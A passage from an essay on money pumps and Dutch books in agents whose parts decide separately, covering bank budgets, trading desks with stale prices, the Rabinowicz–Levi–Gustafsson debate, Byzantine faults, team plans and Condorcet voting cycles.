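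Dividing the same money among more branches leaves less of it available at each one. If ten branches split $100 evenly, each has $10, and a customer who wants $20 can't get it from any of them without a transfer. If the bank wanted every branch to be able to pay $100 immediately, it would have to set aside $1,000. It can leave less money unused by giving larger budgets to branches where it expects more customers. Kent's tokens allow more flexible limits. In one of his examples, a user may spend 10 credits at one site, or a total of 7 at up to three sites on the same continent, or up to 3 on each of five continents.

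Budgets also limit losses from sniping. If New York may sell only 100 shares at $101 before it hears from London, and the price rises from $100 to $105, it loses at most $4 a share, or $400.

A budget does not prevent duplicate payments that fit within it. Two AI instances with $1,000 each could still refund the same $80 order. To prevent this, the store would have to divide the orders as well as the money, for example by letting one instance refund odd-numbered orders and the other even-numbered ones. A customer who reached the wrong instance would then have to wait for a transfer.

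### Cash machines that keep paying

The computer scientist Eric Brewer uses cash machines to illustrate another approach. A machine that loses its connection to the bank can't check balances. The bank can let it keep paying out small sums instead of shutting it down, then correct the accounts when the connection returns.

Suppose a disconnected cash machine will pay each customer up to $200. Someone with an empty account who finds five such machines can take $1,000. The bank can calculate this maximum loss in advance, but the machines do nothing to prevent it.

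Whether the bank should accept the risk depends on how many people exploit it. Suppose 1,000 customers use disconnected machines during an outage, and the bank earns $2 from each, or $2,000 in total. If some of them each withdraw $200 that they don't have and the bank recovers half, it loses $100 per person. Its earnings cover the losses from 20 such customers, or 2% of the total. Ordinary customers might stay below that, but an organized group that knew about the outage could easily exceed it.

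The bank can recover some of the money because it knows whose accounts are overdrawn. A merchant who accepts Bitcoin may not know who the customer is, so he limits his risk by waiting for more confirmations.

The table lists the defenses roughly in order of how much communication they require, from most to least.

| Defense | Communication before a part acts | Attack it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
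| Locks and Spanner's wait | Enough replicas must confirm every change | Conflicting commitments and stale reads | Delay on every write, and longer delays after failures |
| Coordination only where rules require it | Agreement before some actions | Conflicting commitments | Delay on those actions, and no protection for unstated rules |
| Accounts with one owner | A broadcast of each payment | Double-spending | Delay for the broadcast, and parts can't share an account |
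| S-money | One-way reports between sites | Double-spending | Agents at every site, and less privacy or flexibility |
| Batch auctions | Ordinary updates only | Sniping | Delay until the next auction, and sometimes a wider spread |
| Speed bumps | Ordinary updates only | Sniping | Delay for buyers, and offers that disappear |
| Refusing suspicious orders | Ordinary updates only | Sniping | Lost trades with honest customers |
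| Separate budgets | None, except to move money between budgets | Overspending, with a limit on sniping losses | Idle money and refused payments |
| Small payments while disconnected | None until the connection returns | Limits losses from overspending | Losses up to the limit |

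## Whether exploitability comes from disunity or from preferences

The defenses against stale information treat a sure loss as a failure of communication between parts. Philosophers who discuss money pumps usually blame the victim's preferences instead. In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (2014), Wlodek Rabinowicz, who wrote the hats papers with Luc Bovens, argues that people with badly ordered preferences or incoherent credences face a sure loss only if they also decide on each offer separately.

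### Deciding on offers one at a time

The claim covers agents who can do logic and arithmetic and who would rather be better off than worse off. Rabinowicz calls such an agent disunified if it decides on each offer separately, and unified if it makes a single choice among combinations of offers.

Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, gives an example that can be retold as a horse race. A bettor has credence 1/2 that the first horse will win and 1/2 that the second will, but only 3/4 that one or the other will, when it should be 1. A bookmaker sells him a ticket on each horse for $50, which pays $100 if that horse wins, and buys from him, for $75, a ticket that pays $100 if either horse wins. The bettor has paid $100 and received $75. If one of the two horses wins, he collects $100 and pays out $100, and if neither wins, no ticket pays, so he loses $25 in every case.

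If the bettor looked at the three bets together, he could work this out and refuse to take them all. He might still take two, which would not guarantee a loss. His credences would be as incoherent as before, but this bookmaker could not be sure of profiting from them.

According to Rabinowicz, the bettor need not be confused when he likes each bet but dislikes the package, because the value of a whole can differ from the total value of its parts. For example, a knife is more useful than a fork, but a knife and a fork are more useful than two knives.

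A single bet can guarantee a loss if the bettor fails to recognize a logical truth and sells a ticket on it too cheaply. Rabinowicz sets this case aside because such a bettor is not logically competent. He supports the general claim with examples but offers no conclusive proof.

If he is right, Dutch books and money pumps give people a reason to keep their credences coherent and their preferences free of cycles only if they decide on offers one at a time. Most people decide this way because it is easier and they cannot always bind themselves to later choices.

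### Why foresight is not enough

The professor who traded contracts with the dean could avoid the simplest money pump by looking ahead. Rabinowicz blocks this escape by having the dean visit three times and repeat any refused offer on his next visit. The professor knows this in advance. He still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the $20 payments are too small to change that.

| Exchanges accepted | What the professor ends up with |
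|---|---|
| None | A |
| One | C, less $20 |
| Two | B, less $40 |
| Three | A, less $60 |

He reasons backwards. On the last visit he will accept whatever the dean offers, because each exchange gives him something he prefers and no more offers will follow.

On the second visit, he therefore knows that one more exchange is coming. If he has already accepted one, accepting again will leave him with A less $60, and refusing will leave him with B less $40. He prefers A, so he accepts. If he has not yet accepted any, accepting will leave him with B less $40, and refusing will leave him with C less $20. He prefers B, so he accepts in this case too.

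On the first visit, accepting leads to three exchanges and refusing leads to two. He prefers A minus $60 to B minus $40, so he accepts and pays $60 to end up where he started, even though he foresaw every step. He would have avoided this loss if he had made a single choice among the four rows of the table, since the first row is plainly better than the last.

Persistence also defeats foresight in betting. Rabinowicz adapts the argument from Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, and applies it to an example of Christensen's. On Monday, a woman thinks there is a 1/5 chance that by Tuesday her credence in some event will have fallen to 1/2 or lower. She would regard this as undue pessimism, because her credence in the event on that condition is 3/4. The bookmaker sells her two tickets on Monday:

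- One costs $1 and pays $5 if her credence falls that far.
- The other costs $15 and pays $20 if the event occurs, with a refund if her credence doesn't fall.

If her credence falls, he offers on Tuesday to buy a $20 ticket on the event from her for $10, which she will then consider fair. If it doesn't fall, she loses the $1 she paid for the first ticket and gets a refund on the second. If it falls, she gains $4 on the first ticket and loses $5 by selling the second for $10 after buying it for $15. She loses $1 either way.

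Suppose the bookmaker also adds a 10-cent bonus to each bet, and will make Tuesday's offer whatever she does on Monday. Refusing Monday's bets then gains her nothing. On Monday she thinks there is a 1/5 chance that she will make a bad sale on Tuesday and lose $5, an average loss of $1 that she can't prevent. Taking Monday's bets turns the average loss into a certain one, but she also collects 20 cents in bonuses, so she takes them.

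The bets work like Christensen's double-agent Dutch book against himself and his wife, except that the two agents are the woman's earlier and later selves. These selves hold different credences and share a bank account, and the earlier self cannot overrule the later one.

### Levi's objections

In *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002), the philosopher Isaac Levi maintained that these arguments fail to prove their claims. According to Rabinowicz, who quotes him at length, Levi's reason was that the professor never chooses a worse option over a better one. On the dean's first visit, the professor can only accept or refuse the first exchange. He can't choose to refuse all three, because he can predict his later choices but cannot make them yet. Levi compared the $60 to a tax on having certain preferences. Changing one's preferences to avoid a tax may or may not be wise, but rationality doesn't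 demand it, any more than it demands that we stop wanting grapes we can't reach.

Levi thought that simultaneous bets were different, because a person can refuse them all in a single choice. Rabinowicz replies that we can remove this difference. Suppose the professor could settle all three answers on the first visit, and would stick to them, but never thinks of doing so. He could then refuse everything at once, just as the bettor at the horse race can.

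In 2006 Levi answered that an agent who ignores available options is irrational for that reason alone, whether or not it loses money. If so, the victim's preferences are irrelevant, and its irrationality comes entirely from making the decisions separately. Rabinowicz thinks this demands too much, since nobody considers every combination of present and future choices. He would accept a weaker rule that anyone who considers an option should also consider an available option that beats it, if there is one. The professor obeys this rule, because he never considers accepting all three exchanges as a package, and refusing all three does not beat accepting any one of them.

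Levi also objected directly to cycles, arguing that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can't choose rationally among all three, because whichever one he picks, he prefers another. Rabinowicz says that this holds only for some cycles, which he calls vicious. In a benign cycle, the agent regards at least one of the three as worth choosing, even though he prefers another when comparing just the two.

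Rabinowicz and Levi were discussing individual people, and part of the argument changes when an agent's parts are far apart. Rabinowicz calls separate decisions at one moment "a purely theoretical construct", because a person considering one bet would normally be aware of another offered at the same time. He therefore finds arguments about offers made at different times more convincing. But trading desks in London and New York do decide separately at the same moment, because neither can learn of the other's offer in time. Levi's first objection applies to them too, since neither desk can refuse on behalf of both.

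### Gustafsson's case against the preferences

Gustafsson defends the traditional view that money pumps reveal a fault in the preferences themselves. He agrees with Levi that the professor's first choice may be rational given his preferences, but says the argument was never meant to show that choice is irrational. The professor can't be sure of keeping A for free, which would be the better result, because his own cyclic preferences would lead him to trade it away later.

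Gustafsson also thinks the persistent dean argument relies on a doubtful assumption, that the professor would trust himself to choose rationally even after making an irrational choice. By then he might well have lost confidence in himself. In Gustafsson's own version, where the professor can pay at the start to keep A, each choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the trading, so the argument doesn't need that assumption. He describes a longer version in which someone would rationally pay over $1 million for something he could have kept for free.

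An agent might try to avoid exploitation by sticking to a plan to refuse every offer. Gustafsson examines six versions of this idea and rejects them all. Suppose the professor planned to keep A, and the dean now offers him C. If he still prefers C, refusing goes against his own preference. If he has changed his preferences to fit the plan, he has in effect admitted that the old ones were a problem. He might instead value keeping to plans for their own sake, but Gustafsson asks why an old plan should matter once the reasons for adopting it have gone. By then, the chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost.

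Gustafsson relies throughout on the principle that a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. This comes close to assuming that the agent decides on each offer separately, which is the condition Rabinowicz names. Their accounts therefore agree that the pump requires both cyclic preferences and an agent that chooses afresh each time, but they disagree about which to blame. Gustafsson's case for blaming the preferences is somewhat persuasive for a person, because someone who can't trust his future self to keep a plan has good reason to want preferences that don't require one.

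### Violations that need not cost anything

Cycles are only one way to break the standard axioms of rational preference. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that agents can violate some of these axioms without exposing themselves to sure losses. His main example is completeness, the requirement that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

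Suppose a woman can't rank a job in Paris against one in Rome, even if the salary for either changes by $100 a year. She has the Paris job. An exploiter offers her the Rome job in exchange, then offers her the Paris job back at $100 a year less. She has no preference against either exchange, so she might accept both and lose $100 a year.

She can avoid this by following the rule of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. She gave up the Paris job at full pay, so she refuses it at lower pay. The rule never makes her act against a preference, because she has no preference between the Rome job and the lower-paid Paris job.

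Gustafsson discusses a similar policy, under which people keep to a plan unless they prefer to abandon it. He accepts that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this policy, but he sees nothing irrational in dropping the plan when the alternative isn't worse. Thornley's narrower point is only that the agent can avoid the loss, so Gustafsson's objection doesn't affect it.

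Gustafsson concedes a second exception, which involves the continuity axiom. Someone violates continuity if, for example, they prefer two candy bars to one but would not accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second. He cites work by Kowalczyk on a rule that violates continuity, satisfies the other three standard axioms, and cannot be pumped for a sure loss. An exploiter could still charge someone with such preferences a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in the odds.

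Thornley's rule requires memory, which may be a problem for a distributed agent, though he doesn't discuss this. If London exchanges the Paris job for the Rome job and New York doesn't know, New York may then exchange the Rome job for the reduced Paris job. Neither part has cyclic preferences, and each obeys the rule as far as it knows, but together they give up $100 a year for nothing.

### Four combinations, and what information adds

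Rabinowicz's thesis suggests a test that varies whether an agent's parts decide jointly or separately, and whether their attitudes are coherent. He does not carry out this test, which extends his argument. "Coherent" means that the parts share a goal and the same starting credences, obey the rules of probability, and have no cycles in their preferences. Separate decisions need two rows, one for parts with the same information and one for parts with different information.

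| | Coherent attitudes | Incoherent attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| One joint decision | No sure loss | No sure loss, if the agent can calculate |
| Separate decisions, same information | No sure loss | Sure loss possible |
| Separate decisions, different information | Sure loss possible | Sure loss possible |

The bettor at the horse race illustrates the right-hand column. He suffers the loss only when he considers the bets separately instead of together.

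Coherent parts with the same information can't be led into a sure loss if each extra dollar is worth the same to the agent. Each part accepts only trades on which it expects to gain or break even. Since the parts all use the same probabilities, the expected total from all the trades is the sum of their individual expected results, so it can't be negative, as it would be with a sure loss.

The parts' expected gains can no longer be added together when the parts have different information. New York values a share at $100 and sells it for $101, so it expects to gain $1. London has heard the news, values a share at $105 and buys one for $104, so it also expects to gain $1. No single set of probabilities gives both results. New York's sale loses $4 by London's valuation, and London's purchase loses $4 by New York's, so the two trades together lose $3 by either valuation. Either desk would have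 rejected the pair of trades if it had seen both.

Neither desk has made a logical mistake or has badly ordered preferences, and both started from the same beliefs. Rabinowicz's examples don't include this route to sure loss, since the victim in each of them violates some rule. The loss still depends on the desks making separate decisions.

### Delay and Byzantine faults

Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, argues instead that Dutch books against one person, Dutch books spread over time, and disagreements between equally qualified people are possible only when a Byzantine fault has occurred. In such a fault, a component produces arbitrary values, doesn't detect that they are wrong, and may report them differently to different observers.

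The term "Byzantine failure" comes from a puzzle about generals besieging a city. They must all attack or all retreat, but a traitor can tell one colleague that he will attack and another that he will retreat. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed in 1982 that agreement with *t* traitors requires at least 3*t* + 1 generals, or four for a single traitor, unless messages carry signatures that nobody can forge. Engineers call it a Byzantine failure when a fault overcomes such protections and the system fails to agree.

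Miller's simplest case is two friends who add up the same restaurant bill and get different totals. Both know arithmetic, so one of them must have skipped a line or forgotten to carry a digit. With nobody else to ask, they can't tell which. In the case of Christensen's couple, he likewise treats the wife's pessimism about the weather as a possible malfunction. He treats the bettor with incoherent credences as a single mind that has made an error and not corrected it.

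The comparison explains why such disagreements can be hard to settle, but Miller takes it too far. He says that ideally rational agents with no such faults would disagree only because they had different evidence, and concludes that nobody could make a double-agent Dutch book against them. The conclusion doesn't follow, because different evidence is enough to make such a book possible. The desks in London and New York have no faults, and an outsider still takes $3 from them.

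Miller could reply that his definition of a Dutch book requires the bookmaker to have no evidence that the bettor lacks, and that the outsider who compares quotes has evidence each desk lacks. This defends the claim only if we compare the outsider with each desk separately, because together the desks know everything he does. Miller's account also doesn't cover plain delay, since he deliberately leaves out questions of timing on the grounds that these betting games proceed in turns.

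An agent can deal with delay by waiting, because a delayed message is correct when it arrives and every part eventually receives the same one. Even two parts can resolve their differences this way. Waiting doesn't help against a Byzantine fault, where a part keeps sending different figures to different parts. The agent then needs extra parts to outvote the faulty one, or signatures that expose it. A part that has received no message may not be able to tell whether the cause is delay or a fault.

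Miller's practical advice applies to both. He says it is irrational to visit a bookmaker with your partner if you share an account and think your beliefs conflict. Similarly, New York might stop quoting when it suspects that London has news.

### A plan chosen in advance

The strongest argument against blaming stale information rests on New York's option of refusing to trade. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied teams, groups whose members share a goal but have different information. A team plan tells each member what to do for every piece of information they might receive. The members choose the plan together beforehand, then carry it out separately. The argument below uses Marschak and Radner's framework but is not taken from their work.

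One possible plan is for every part to refuse every offer, which yields zero. By the team's own probabilities, the best plan must do at least as well on average, so it has no expected loss. It therefore can't have a sure loss either, however slow the messages between the parts.

In an invented example, the firm must decide in advance whether New York should offer shares at $101 while it waits for news from London. If there is no news, an ordinary customer buys 10% of the time, which makes the firm $1. If there is news, an outsider buys from New York and sells to London, and the firm loses $3.

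| Chance of news | Gain from customers in 1,000 cases | Loss to the outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $99 | $30 | +$69 |
| 10% | $90 | $300 | −$210 |

The firm does better by not offering the shares if the chance of news is 10%, but it should offer them if the chance is 1%. The two plans are equally good at about 3.2%.

When the chance is 1%, the outsider still takes $3 from the firm in ten cases out of 1,000. Each of those losses is certain once the news is out, but the plan that allows them makes money overall. An observer who sees the firm sell at $101 and buy at $104 therefore can't conclude that its preferences are faulty, or even that it planned badly.

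Gustafsson's objection to keeping plans does not apply here. The professor would later prefer to break his plan, but New York never has to act against its preferences as long as it expects London to follow the best plan. If New York could do better on average by departing from that plan after receiving some piece of information, a plan that included the departure would be better than the best plan, which is impossible.

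This limits what the four-case test shows. Having different information leads to a losing policy only if the parts also set their policies separately or badly. A firm whose desks plan together can be unified in the sense relevant to exploitability, even though the desks can't communicate before each trade.

The argument fails when the agent isn't free to refuse. Some market makers must quote prices under their contracts, and a bank must let depositors withdraw their money. If the firm had to offer shares at $101 even when the chance of news was 10%, every plan open to it might lose money on average.

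The plan can also go out of date. Suppose a store's London instance refunds odd-numbered orders and its New York instance refunds even-numbered ones, and the store then swaps the assignments. If New York gets the new plan first, both instances will refund order 7 until London gets it too. Either plan would have prevented this if both instances had been following it, but they were following different plans, much as the Litecoin nodes were following different rules when their chain split. The store could have told both instances to stop paying refunds until each had confirmed the new plan, though customers would have had to wait.

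Unforeseen offers are harder to deal with. A plan can require each part to refuse any offer the plan doesn't cover, but this restores the guarantee only if the part recognizes that the offer is new. When a customer opens two chats about one order, each AI instance sees an ordinary refund request, which the plan covers, and doesn't see the second chat, which the plan doesn't cover. An agent can also misjudge its probabilities. A firm that puts the chance of news at 1% when it is 10% will choose a plan that looks profitable but loses $210 in 1,000 cases.

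### Ignorance, shared accounts and repeated losses

A critic might say that stale information is only ignorance, and that anyone can lose money to someone who knows more. Rabinowicz accepts the general point, so he requires that the exploiter know no more than the victim, and adds that the victim must therefore know her own credences. The two desks meet this condition only together.

The critic is right that nobody reasoned badly, but the firm would have avoided this particular loss if London had not heard the news either. Both desks would then have kept the same quotes, and someone who knew only those quotes could not have been sure of a profit. London's learning the news made the firm as a whole better informed, but it also created the gap between the desks.

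Another objection comes from Christensen, who held that a husband and wife can disagree about the weather without either being irrational. If the pair isn't a single agent, its losses aren't evidence about what makes agents exploitable. This is convincing for strangers, and fairly convincing for couples, who have lives and opinions of their own. It is less convincing for two desks that exist to carry out one firm's business with its money. Calling the firm irrational would still be a further step, and we can explain its losses without it. That explanation depends on the fact that one owner bears the loss and could have set both desks' policies.

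Stale facts and cyclic preferences differ most clearly in whether the exploitation can be repeated. The dean can keep charging the professor while nothing in the world changes, but the outsider needs fresh news once New York has caught up. This suggests that we can tell the two causes apart by holding the facts fixed, waiting until every message has arrived, and making the same offers again. If the losses stop, stale information was probably responsible.

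The test has exceptions. Christensen's couple would keep losing if neither ever deferred to the other, since their disagreement doesn't depend on a delay. Stale information can also permit repeated losses if the adversary creates the changes himself instead of waiting for news, as in double-spending. A customer who collects two refunds on one order can do it again, but he has to place a new order each time.

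### Outdated goals and majority votes

Parts may also disagree about what the agent wants. Suppose a firm that used to prefer gold to silver now prefers silver, and London has heard of the change but New York hasn't. London pays an outsider $1 to exchange his silver bar for its gold one. The outsider takes the gold bar to New York, which pays him $1 to take its silver bar in exchange. He again has a silver bar and has gained $2, while the firm still has one gold bar and one silver bar.

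To an outsider, the firm seems to prefer silver to gold and also gold to silver. Each desk has well-ordered preferences, but one desk's are out of date. Bad preferences and bad information are hard to separate here, because the agent's goals are themselves information that its parts must share. As with a stale price, the remedy is to update the desk that has the old information. Once New York hears of the change, the firm's preferences are consistent again, and no desk has had to give up cyclic preferences.

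Disunity can also produce a lasting cycle when no information is out of date. Gustafsson mentions an old result about majority voting, due to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose an agent has three parts, which rank the professor's contracts as follows:

- The first part prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Each ranking is coherent, but if the agent decides by majority vote, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. These are the same cyclic preferences as the professor's, so the dean could charge this agent $20 per exchange indefinitely. The losses would continue even if the facts didn't change, so the repetition test would indicate that they come from preferences, even though no part has cyclic preferences.

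Faster messages wouldn't help, because each part may already know everything the others know. The parts could protect themselves by voting on whole sequences of exchanges. All three parts would rather keep contract A than end up with the same contract and $60 less, so they would unanimously vote against making all three exchanges.
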